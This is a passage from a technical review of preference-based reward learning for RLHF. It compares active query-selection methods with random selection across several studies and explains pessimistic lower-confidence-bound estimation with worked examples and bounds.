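Their method therefore uses posterior sampling to build a short list of candidate policies, each of them optimal for some reward function drawn from the posterior. Let $G(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, which is uncertain because the reward is. The method picks the two candidates with the greatest uncertainty about the difference in their total rewards, and then the question $q$ whose answer tells most about that difference:

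$$\pi_1,\pi_2=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\big),\qquad q^*=\arg\max_q I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,\text{answer to }q\big).$$

If the posterior is normal, both steps only require comparing variances. The first step is to find the difference with the largest variance, and the second is to find the question whose answer would leave the smallest variance.

With the three answers, this agrees with D-optimal design. Comparing A and B directly most reduces the uncertainty about which is better (last column of the table). The two approaches differ if D has won only 1 of its 4 comparisons with C. Another comparison of D with C raises the determinant by 25%, the same as another comparison of B with C. But it leaves the standard error of A minus B at 1.18, and the chance that D is the best answer is only about 2%.

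The example also shows a weakness in the method, which depends heavily on how the system compiles its list of candidates. The first step looks for the most uncertain difference among the candidates without accounting for how likely each one is to be the best. If one unlucky draw puts D on the list, the next query compares B and D, because their difference has a variance of 2.67, against 1.38 for A and B.

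In simulated experiments, Lindner and colleagues' method produced large gains in some tasks. In one, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated clips of its behaviour. After 20 ratings, the policy learned with their method fell short of the best policy by 2.4 for one robot and 2.2 for another. Choosing the clips that gave the most information about the reward as a whole led to shortfalls of 13.3 and 17.2, no better than choosing clips at random. Their method did not necessarily produce a more accurate reward model overall. It first chose clips from near the start, where early policies stayed, and then from other areas once the policies had begun to move.

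These were numerical ratings, though, and results from comparisons were less clear. In a driving simulator, the method did only slightly better than choosing queries by information gain about the reward. On eight standard robotics tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons of clips, it learned faster on average, but in a few tasks it did worse than random selection.

It was also slow to run, because the system has to keep training the candidate policies. The corridor tasks took about 40 hours instead of two or three. When the system trained the candidates only once, at the start, the shortfalls rose to 7.6 and 12, so much of the benefit came from keeping the list up to date. Lindner and colleagues add that a reward model trained for one environment in this way may generalize poorly to others, because it has learned only what mattered for the choice at hand.

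Two years later, *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a related argument to explain why apparently informative queries had often helped so little. Queries that improve the reward model overall may concern behaviour that has little to do with what the policy is currently learning, a problem the paper named query-policy misalignment. It proposed selecting queries that match the current policy and changing how the system reuses past experience during training, and reported that this substantially reduced the human feedback and interaction with the environment that training needed.

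This is simpler than keeping a list of candidate policies, but it can leave a mistaken reward estimate uncorrected. If an early error makes a kind of behaviour look bad, the current policy may avoid it, and queries that follow the policy closely would then never correct the estimate. Posterior sampling would still propose that behaviour occasionally, as long as the labels leave a real chance that it is the best.

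## Do chosen queries beat random ones?

A selection score predicts how informative a label will be. To test whether using the score reduces the number of labels needed, researchers compare it with picking the same number of pairs at random. Random selection takes almost no computation, needs no uncertainty estimate, and spreads queries across the whole pool. It can fail badly in theory, and in experiments it has done much worse than score-based selection in some cases and better in others.

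### A case where random prompts fail

Most developers of language models draw prompts at random, sample two responses to each and send every pair to annotators. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that drawing prompts at random can leave a gap in reward that does not shrink as labels come in, as long as labels are few compared with prompts.

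Their example has $N$ prompts and a budget of $T$ labels, with $T$ much smaller than $N$. Every prompt has the same two possible responses, $a$ and $a'$, and $a$ is always better. The reward is a weighted sum of two features with true weights $\theta^*$. The difference in features between $a$ and $a'$ is $z_g$ for all the prompts except one, and $z_b$ for the exception:

$$\theta^*=\alpha\begin{pmatrix}1/2\\\sqrt3/2\end{pmatrix},\qquad z_g=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad z_b=\begin{pmatrix}-1/2\\\sqrt3/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

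The true reward gap is $\alpha/2$ in both cases, since $z_g^\top\theta^*=\alpha/2$ and $z_b^\top\theta^*=\alpha(-\tfrac14+\tfrac34)=\alpha/2$.

The learner draws $T$ prompts at random, collects one label for each, and fits the weights by maximum likelihood over vectors of norm at most $\alpha$. Suppose it never draws the exceptional prompt and every label favours $a$. The labels then concern only the first feature, so the likelihood is highest when that feature gets all the weight, at $\hat\theta=(\alpha,0)$. For the exceptional prompt this gives $z_b^\top\hat\theta=-\alpha/2$, so the learner picks the wrong response and loses $\alpha/2$.

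This outcome is likely. The learner misses the exceptional prompt with probability $(1-1/N)^T$. Das and colleagues set $\alpha=2\log(N-1)$, so that each label favours $a$ with probability $1-1/N$. Both things happen together with probability

$$\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^{2T}\ge1-\frac{2T}{N}.$$

With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, the learner fails at least 90% of the time, and its loss is 9.2.

A learner that chooses its prompts would need only two labels. After one label for an ordinary prompt, it would query the exceptional prompt, whose reward difference is now the most uncertain. If both labels favour $a$, the maximum-likelihood weights point halfway between $z_g$ and $z_b$, which is the direction of $\theta^*$.

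The theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is only 0.0009, so the failure matters mainly if a mistake on a rare prompt is dangerous. The failure also requires the exceptional prompt to be very rare. If 1% of prompts were like it, 500 random draws would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one.

Das and colleagues' own algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), calculates $z^\top H^{-1}z$ for every available pair, where $H$ is the Fisher information so far plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. It then queries the prompt and two responses with the largest value. This value is the variance of the estimated reward difference, which the determinant lemma multiplied by a factor for label noise. APO omits that factor. Das and colleagues choose both responses this way because a random second response would almost always lose, so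 we would learn little from the label.

Das and colleagues prove that APO's loss on the worst prompt is at most of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, ignoring logarithms and the size of the weights, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is again the largest possible value of $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. In the version published in 2025, they add a lower bound of order $d/\sqrt T$ for problems in which the possible responses form a $d$-dimensional hypercube. The rate is therefore close to the best possible, apart from $\kappa$ and a logarithm. APO also succeeds in the example with one exceptional prompt, but this does not follow from the upper bound. The labels there are so predictable that $\kappa$ is about $N^2$, and for budgets below $N$ the bound exceeds the largest loss that could occur.

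They also tested a simpler version of APO on language models. In one experiment, GPT-2 learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier in place of the annotator. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 available pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Another experiment used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with 2,000 labels each for APO and random selection. The policy trained on APO's choices won 60% of its comparisons with the policy trained on random ones.

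The second experiment was designed to favour selection. Pairs with a reward difference between −1 and 1 made up 56% of the training set, compared with about 43% of the collection it came from, and Das and colleagues say random sampling is more likely to do badly with such a mix. The simpler version leaves the label weights out of $H$, so with fixed features its choices do not depend on any label. Its gains must therefore come from the variety of the pairs it chooses.

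### Early experiments in robotics and games

Experiments with robots and games years earlier had been less favourable to selecting queries. Christiano and colleagues started with ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and chose the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. They repeated the training with random queries, using 700 synthetic labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. In some tasks, selecting by disagreement gave worse results than random queries did. They called their method a crude approximation and suggested that future work should estimate the expected value of the information in each answer.

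Querying throughout training, by contrast, clearly helped. With labels only from the start of training, the system sometimes learned in Pong to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

The annotator in these tests made no mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with simulated annotators that have human weaknesses. One chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, and another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A third is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of a clip. A fourth can skip a query when both clips are poor, and a fifth can call two similar clips equally good. Both learning algorithms in the benchmark often did poorly with the two annotators that give wrong labels.

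Lee and colleagues compared ways of selecting queries on one of their four tasks, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels and ten runs each. Selecting by ensemble disagreement and by entropy both beat random selection. Choosing clips that were as different from one another as possible did not beat random selection, and it slowed the system down. With the annotator that can declare ties, the uncertainty-based methods received more ties than random selection did but still trained better robots.

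The objection to entropy still stands despite its success here. Most of these annotators are deterministic, so when the reward model predicts an even split, the cause is usually epistemic uncertainty rather than disagreement among annotators, and entropy is a reasonable measure of that uncertainty. One task is also a narrow basis for ranking methods, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of design choices vary from task to task.

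### Choosing responses from a fixed language model

The first strong result for language models came from Google DeepMind. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, the smaller of the two models in the experiment, wrote 100 candidate responses, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. They compared four ways of choosing one pair:

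- Passive exploration takes two ordinary samples from the language model.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high estimated rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair on which an ensemble disagrees most.
- Double Thompson sampling is the posterior sampling rule described earlier, with two random members of the ensemble as the draws.

The ensemble consisted of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano's last layer. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and fitted to Anthropic's preference data simulated the annotator. In each test of progress, the learned reward model picked the best of 100 new responses, and the simulated annotator compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

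Double Thompson sampling needed the fewest labels to reach a given level of performance, and at high levels it needed far fewer than passive exploration. It beat Boltzmann exploration, the best-performing method that used a single estimate of the reward, by a wide margin. It also beat infomax, although both used the same kind of ensemble. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax may use labels on responses that earlier answers have already shown to be poor.

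The language model never changed, so none of this gain could have come from training on newer responses. But the test suited active selection. Picking the best of 100 responses can make a response up to 100 times as likely as it is in ordinary samples, so the reward model had to score unusually good responses accurately. Passive exploration rarely collects preferences on such responses. Part of the better methods' gain came from covering the responses that the test would use.

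### A tenfold saving in labels

Several of the same researchers later trained the language model as well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. Their best algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the quality that ordinary offline training reached with 200,000.

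All of these labels came from a simulator rather than people. It scored both responses with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, then drew a preference at random using the Bradley-Terry probability. The same simulator judged the final policies. It applies one consistent scale of quality and follows exactly the choice model that the algorithm assumes, whereas real annotators may do neither.

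The four algorithms in the comparison form a sequence.

1. Offline training collects all the labels on responses from the starting policy, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy.
2. Periodic training does this repeatedly. After every 25,600 labels it trains a new reward model and policy from the original starting point, and uses the new policy to write the next responses.
3. Online training updates both models after every 64 labels. For each prompt the current policy writes sixteen responses, and the simulator compares two of them chosen at random.
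4. Information-directed exploration is online training in which an uncertainty model chooses the two responses.

The uncertainty model adds 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model. One network in each pair has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. Training brings the 100 pairs' predictions closer together on responses like those already labelled. On unfamiliar responses, the trained networks don't cancel out the random ones, so the predictions stay apart. The added networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. For each prompt, the algorithm considers all 120 pairs of responses that can be formed from sixteen and queries the pair with the highest ensemble disagreement. Its ensemble has 100 models, while Christiano and colleagues used three.

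In one example from the paper, the model had to say whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The ensemble disagreed least about the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about a pair in which one answer was "positive" and the other "Neutral." Selecting pairs by disagreement avoids pairs like the first, which a random draw can easily produce and whose labels provide almost no information.

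The tenfold saving compares the fourth algorithm with the first, so selection accounts for only part of it. Going from offline to online training also means that the responses are newer and that the policy trains on the best and worst of the sixteen responses as well as on the labelled pair. Asghari and colleagues also add an "affirmative nudge", a small positive constant in the policy's training signal that slightly raises the probability of every response it trains on. Without it, their online training improved for a while and then collapsed.

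Comparing online training with information-directed exploration is a cleaner test of selection. Information-directed exploration changes how the algorithm chooses pairs and replaces the reward model's linear last layer with a small network, a change that did not help the other algorithms. Selection improved the results further. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains, but they show the separate gains only as curves and do not report how many labels selection alone saved.

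They also project a 1,000-fold saving, with one million labels doing the work of one billion. This is an extrapolation. They fit the win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\frac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b},$$

using separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each algorithm. Setting two such curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to $n^{\rho-1}$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the two values of $b$. To rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at one million, the saving must grow 100-fold while $n$ grows 50-fold, which requires $\rho\approx2.2$. If $\rho$ were 1.8, the saving at one million labels would be about 230. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment.

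### Random selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about selection. The study used online DPO, in which a judge labels new pairs of responses from the current policy throughout training. It trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of 10,000 examples: two from Anthropic's data, for harmlessness and helpfulness, and one from UltraFeedback, an instruction-following dataset. The judges were three reward models of varying quality (DeBERTa, Beaver and Skywork) and three versions of GPT-5.

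One experiment compared random selection with active preference learning. Active preference learning first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy gives low probability to the responses it produces. From these prompts, it then chooses the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Both methods used the same number of labels and the same amount of training, and each ran with three random seeds.

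Oh and colleagues report a win rate and a capability change. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the trained policy to the starting one. The capability change is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across seven standard benchmarks. The results varied widely, as the following cases show.

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Capability change, random | Capability change, selected |
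|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 93% | 72% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 43% | 62% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

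Oh and colleagues describe the benefit of selection as negligible, but their results are somewhat less favorable than that. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and in all six that used a GPT-5 judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on selected pairs gave win rates between 49% and 52%, so the policy was about as good after training as before.

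The large drops in capability come from runs that collapsed. A mean of −12.4 with a standard deviation of 14.1 over three seeds suggests that some runs failed badly while others were fine. In one collapsed run, Gemma-2B trained against Beaver for harmlessness gave shorter and shorter responses until all sixteen sampled responses were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%. This is an extreme case of overoptimization, since empty responses contain nothing harmful.

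On harmlessness, selection prevented most of these collapses for Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may reduce variance when training is fragile. The results for instructions do not support this as a general claim. With DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost capability under selection but gained it under random choice. With Skywork as judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B each lost more than 9 points under both methods.

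Selection was also slow. A full cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time saved no labels in these experiments, and saving some would have mattered little because the labels came from models and were cheap. With expert annotators, saving even a few labels could easily justify three extra minutes of computing.

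### Why the results differ

| Study | How it selected queries | What it compared them with | Result of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Disagreement among 3 reward models | Random clips of recent behaviour | Worse in some tasks |
| Lee and colleagues | Disagreement or entropy | Random clips of past behaviour | Better in the one task tested |
| Das and colleagues | Uncertainty in fixed features | Random pairs from a dataset | Better |
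| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Double Thompson sampling with 10 networks | Two samples from a fixed model | Much better |
| Asghari and colleagues | Disagreement among 100 networks | Two random samples from the current policy | Better, by an unstated amount |
| Oh and colleagues | High policy entropy, then large implicit reward differences | Random pairs from the current policy | About equal or worse |

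Some of the apparent conflict between the two 2026 papers comes from their baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, which Oh and colleagues did not test. Their random baseline already uses new responses from the current policy, like the third algorithm of Asghari and colleagues. If online updating produces most of the saving, both papers' measurements could be correct. They still disagree about whether selecting queries helps beyond online updating, where Asghari and colleagues found a clear improvement.

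Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the pool of candidates, arguing that the current policy's responses are already so relevant and varied that a random pair is a good one. This is plausible, because selection can only help if some candidates are much more informative than others. In the example with answers A, B and C, a random choice among the three comparisons raises the determinant by 20% on average and the best choice raises it by 34.5%, so selecting helps less than doubling the number of labels would. In Das and colleagues' theoretical example, one prompt in 10,000 carries nearly all the missing information, so selecting saves thousands of labels.

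But selection still helped in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, where the pool also came from the current policy, so a relevant pool alone doesn't make selection useless. None of these studies changed the pool's size or variety while keeping everything else the same, so how much either matters is unknown.

Differences in model size explain little. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models may benefit even less from selecting queries, because pretraining has already taught them most of what they need. But the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, which is larger than any model they trained, did benefit. Selection does not seem to require a larger model either, since GPT-2 and Gemini Nano also gained from it. All of these models are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

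The quality of the uncertainty estimate is a more promising explanation. Although Oh and colleagues call their method uncertainty-based, neither of its steps measures epistemic uncertainty about the reward. A policy can have high entropy because a prompt has many good answers. A large difference in implicit reward means the policy already predicts confidently which response is better, so the method favors pairs whose labels are easiest for it to predict. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the differences carry no information.

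Such pairs are also weak training examples for DPO. If $m$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, the slope of the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ has size $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 when $m=0$ and only about 0.05 when $m=3$. A label therefore hardly changes the policy when the implicit rewards already strongly favor the preferred response. This could explain why Qwen2.5-7B barely improved, though Oh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

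The experiments with a fixed language model provide the best evidence that uncertainty estimates matter. All four methods used the same language model and simulated annotator, and the three active methods chose from the same number of candidates. The best method with an uncertainty estimate clearly beat the best one without. The gap between double Thompson sampling and infomax shows that the rule for using the estimate matters too. Asghari and colleagues nonetheless chose pairs by the infomax rule two years later and did not report a test against double Thompson sampling.

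Whether the system keeps a separate reward model could matter just as much. With a reward model, one informative label improves the scores of many other responses. The online algorithms of Asghari and colleagues train the policy on 512 ordered pairs of responses for every 64 labels, and the reward model alone scores most of those pairs. In online DPO, the policy trains directly on each labelled pair, so a pair chosen for its information also has to be a good training example. Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a reward model and found it better than offline training but not competitive with their method. They did not report whether choosing queries helped in that version.

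The published data cannot separate these last two explanations, because Oh and colleagues used a poor measure of uncertainty and no reward model, while Asghari and colleagues used a good measure and a reward model. An experiment that tested each measure with and without a reward model, using the same pool and the same number of labels, would show how much each factor contributes. It would also need human annotators, because none of the six studies tested selection with people answering the queries as they arose, and people may answer less reliably on the pairs that a model scores as most informative.

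## Why a conservative estimate helps

Developers eventually have to train a policy on the labels they have, however well the system chose its queries. In the example with three answers, B has the highest estimated reward, but only four labels support it. The simplest conservative rule subtracts one standard error from each estimate before comparing them. This lower confidence bound is 0.77 for A and −0.06 for B, and C stays at 0 as the baseline, so the system picks A. Subtracting anything more than 0.11 standard errors would put A ahead of B.

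Researchers call this approach pessimism. The argument for it is short, and it shows which conditions the approach needs.

### How optimization favours overestimates

Suppose A's estimated and true rewards are both 1, and ten other answers each have a true reward of 0 and an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1.15, like B's. The highest of the ten estimates is 1.77 on average, and a system that picks the answer with the highest estimate picks one of these ten 88% of the time. This happens because taking the maximum favors estimates with positive errors, even though each error is equally likely to be negative.

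A penalty helps here because A's estimate is much more precise than the others, so the penalty lowers it less. If A's standard error is 0.23, subtracting one standard error from each estimate cuts the chance of a wrong pick from 88% to 39%, and subtracting two cuts it to 7%. If all eleven estimates were equally noisy, the penalty would lower them all by the same amount and wouldn't change the pick.

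The general argument compares true values with scores. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of policy $\pi$, let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the score that the system maximizes, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest score. For any comparison policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. This assumes that training finds the maximum. If training finds a policy with a lower score, the loss can grow by the difference.

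The last bracket is the amount by which the score overestimates the chosen policy. If the score is the plain estimate, keeping this bracket small requires accurate estimates for every policy that might score highest. If the score is a valid lower bound, the bracket cannot be positive. The bound has to hold for all policies at once because the choice of $\hat\pi$ depends on the same labels. Subtracting one standard error still failed so often because that bound holds for a single answer about 84% of the time, but for all ten noisy answers together only 18% of the time.

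That leaves the first bracket, which is how far the lower bound lies below the true value of the comparison policy. Suppose the score is the plain estimate minus a width $w(\pi)$, and the estimate is within $w(\pi)$ of the truth. The bracket is then at most $2w(\pi)$, and so

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_\pi\big[J(\pi)-2w(\pi)\big].$$

Coverage matters only in this last step, and only for the comparison policy. The system does nearly as well as any policy that the labels cover well, even if the labels provide almost no information about thousands of bad policies. The bound accounts only for the error from having few labels, so a bias that annotators share can make the bound wrong no matter how many labels there are.

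### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this argument into a method for linear rewards, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, with known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta$. The method first finds the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$. It then measures how well the $n$ labelled pairs cover each direction in feature space with the matrix

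$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top+\lambda I,$$

where $z_i$ is again the difference in features within pair $i$, and $\lambda$ is a small number that makes $M$ invertible. Apart from $\lambda$, this is the Fisher information divided by $n$, without the factors $p(1-p)$.

Writing $\|u\|_M$ for $\sqrt{u^\top Mu}$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true weights $\theta^*$ satisfy

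$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_M\le f,\qquad f=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $B$ limits the length of $\theta$, $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ that the assumptions allow, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The proof shows that the negative log-likelihood curves upward by at least $\gamma$ in this norm, while the noise in its slope at the true weights shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. The minimum is therefore at most about $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$ from the true weights.

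The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$. It is narrow in directions that many comparisons cover and long in directions that few cover. The pessimistic score of a policy is the lowest value that any weights in the ellipsoid give it. Let $\phi_\pi$ be the average features of the policy's responses, and let $v$ be a fixed reference vector that serves as the baseline. Then

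$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_\theta\ \theta^\top(\phi_\pi-v)=\hat\theta^\top(\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\|\phi_\pi-v\|_{M^{-1}}.$$

With $a=\phi_\pi-v$, the substitution $u=M^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)$ turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius $f$ and the value into $\hat\theta^\top a+(M^{-1/2}a)^\top u$. This value is lowest when $u$ has length $f$ and points in the opposite direction to $M^{-1/2}a$.

The score has the form of an estimate minus a width, so the argument above applies and gives

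$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2f\,\|\phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{M^{-1}}$$

for the best policy $\pi^*$, or for any other policy in its place. The last factor measures coverage. It differs from the ratio that Song and colleagues use, because it concerns directions in feature space and not individual responses. A response that nobody has judged can still have good coverage if its features resemble those in the data.

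Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve much on this bound. For every method, there is a problem with coverage factor at most $\Lambda$ on which it loses at least on the order of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, once $n$ is large enough. The upper bound has the same order if $1/\gamma$ is treated as a constant.

The penalty applies to the policy's average features, not to each response separately. Suppose the weight of one feature is very uncertain, and the policy's responses have a value of +1 on that feature for half of the prompts and −1 for the other half. The feature averages to zero, so it adds nothing to the penalty, whereas penalizing each response separately would add a penalty for every prompt. Penalizing the average is less cautious but harder to compute, because the score is no longer a sum over prompts.

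### An accurate estimate that gives a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues also construct a case in which choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward leads to the wrong choice, however many labels there are. The case has four answers and true weights $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$.

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
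| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Annotators compare answers 1 and 2 in all but one of the $n$ queries, which determines the second weight very precisely. The remaining query compares answer 2 with answer 3 and is the only evidence about the first weight. The annotator prefers answer 2 in that query with probability $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. When that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight grows, so the estimate is the largest value the limit on $\theta$ allows. With a limit of $B=2$ and many labels, that is about 1.36, although the true weight is −1. The system then picks answer 1 or 2, whose reward is at least 1 lower than answer 4's.

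The estimate is still accurate in the norm above. Apart from the small term with $\lambda$, $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_M^2$ is the average squared error in the predicted reward differences of the labelled pairs, and only one of the $n$ pairs involves the first weight. After 10,000 labels, the error in that weight contributes only $2.36/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.024$ to the norm. A reward model can therefore have a very small average error on its training pairs and still lead to a bad choice.

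The pessimistic score avoids this. For answers 1 and 2 the coverage factor is about $\sqrt n$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in $f$, so their penalty never shrinks. For answer 4 the factor is about 1, so the penalty falls towards zero. Answer 3 has no penalty when $v=0$, so the system may choose it, at a loss of only 0.1, until the penalty on answer 4 is small enough. In simulations of this case with 10 to 500 labels, repeated 100 times at each size, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank but the greedy policy's did not.

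Zhu and colleagues link this failure to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. The mechanism is similar, but this example is extreme because the decisive pair, answers 2 and 3, is labeled only once. With ten labels for that pair, the chance that answer 2 wins the majority would fall from 27% to 3%.

### The choice of baseline

Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so a standard error for a single response is a standard error for the difference between that response and some baseline. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them gives information only about the second feature. If the baseline vector $v$ is 0, the penalty on the first response grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. If $v$ is the second response's feature vector, the first feature cancels and the coverage factor is at most 1.

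The baseline can also change which answer wins. Suppose B wins the same share of its comparisons with C as before but has many more labels, with 48 wins in 64. Its estimated reward is still 1.10, but its standard error falls to 0.29. B's lower bound against C is now 0.81, so B beats A. With A as the baseline, B's estimated advantage is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.37, so its lower bound is negative and A wins.

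| Baseline | Bound for A | Bound for B | Bound for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0 | B |
| A | 0 | −0.26 | −1.22 | A |
| B | −0.47 | 0 | −1.39 | B |

Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant vector from the features leaves the resulting policy unchanged, which is true of the policy with the highest estimate but, as the table shows, not once the score includes a penalty. The number of standard errors subtracted also matters. Against C, subtracting two instead of one puts A narrowly ahead of B again, at 0.54 to 0.52.

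The guarantee holds for every baseline $v$ at once because the ellipsoid does not depend on $v$, but the guarantee's size and practical meaning do. The baseline has no penalty, so it works as a default that another response must beat by more than the uncertainty in the comparison. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline, which keeps the coverage factor small for many responses. If developers mainly want to avoid making a deployed model worse, the average features of that model's responses are a more natural choice.

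### Trajectories and general reward functions

When annotators compare clips of behaviour, the same method works with the features summed over each clip. Zhu and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for the case where the system knows how the environment responds to actions and can therefore work out which states a policy will visit. The constant $1/\gamma$ grows with clip length, which weakens the bound. If the largest reward gap per step is 0.5, then $1/\gamma$ is about 4 for a single step and about 150 for ten steps, because the total gap can reach 5.

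Pessimism is harder to apply when annotators compare two single actions by how well things would go if the system acted optimally afterwards. These labels give bounds on an action's value under the best policy, but pessimism needs a lower bound on the value of every candidate policy. Zhu and colleagues say that pessimism is hard to introduce with these labels when the data have gaps.

The three-bracket argument does not depend on linear rewards. Any set of reward functions that contains the true one with high probability can replace the ellipsoid, such as all functions in a class that fit the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. A policy's score is again its lowest value under any reward function in the set, relative to a baseline. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a guarantee for general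 function classes from another 2023 paper led by Zhan. The guarantee requires pessimism, good coverage and a reward class that contains the true reward. Under these conditions, the loss shrinks as labels accumulate and grows with the complexity of the class.

Pessimism is unnecessary when the data have enough coverage. Zhan and colleagues' method selects all its comparisons in advance, then maximizes the estimated reward without a penalty. These comparisons cover every direction in which the candidate policies differ, so the estimate is accurate for all the policies and the last bracket is small even without pessimism.

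### Too much caution and loose bounds

A pessimistic system passes up good policies that the labels do not cover. In the original example, where B has only four labels, picking A slightly lowers the expected reward if we take the estimates at face value. The argument for pessimism is that it limits the loss, which is a different goal from maximizing expected reward.

A Bayesian can correct for selection without deliberately underestimating rewards. Suppose that before seeing any labels, we expect rewards relative to C to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Combining this prior with the labels shrinks A's estimate only from 0.99 to 0.95 but B's from 1.10 to 0.47, so A ranks first without a penalty. This correction depends on a reasonable prior, unlike the argument for lower bounds. Without such a prior, the size of the penalty determines how much reward the system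 gives up. If the penalty exceeds 4.4 standard errors, even A's lower bound falls below zero, and the system returns to the baseline C although A won 73 of 100 comparisons against it.

Penalties taken directly from the theory are far larger than that. The three-answer example has two weights and 104 labels. If we take $C=1$, 95% confidence and rewards that differ by at most 3, the formula of Zhu and colleagues gives A a penalty of 4.9, or 22 ordinary standard errors. A's lower bound is then about −4, even though we assumed that no reward difference is below −3. Most of the excess comes from the factor $1/\gamma$, which is calculated as if every comparison were the least informative one possible.

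Neural networks make the problem worse. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the new bound includes a term that does not go to zero, however many labels there are. They also say their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network and point to heuristic alternatives. Chen and colleagues object that other bounds can't be computed because they depend on the unknown true parameters or on the complexity of the reward class. They derive a bound that depends on the learned parameters and goes to zero as labels accumulate.

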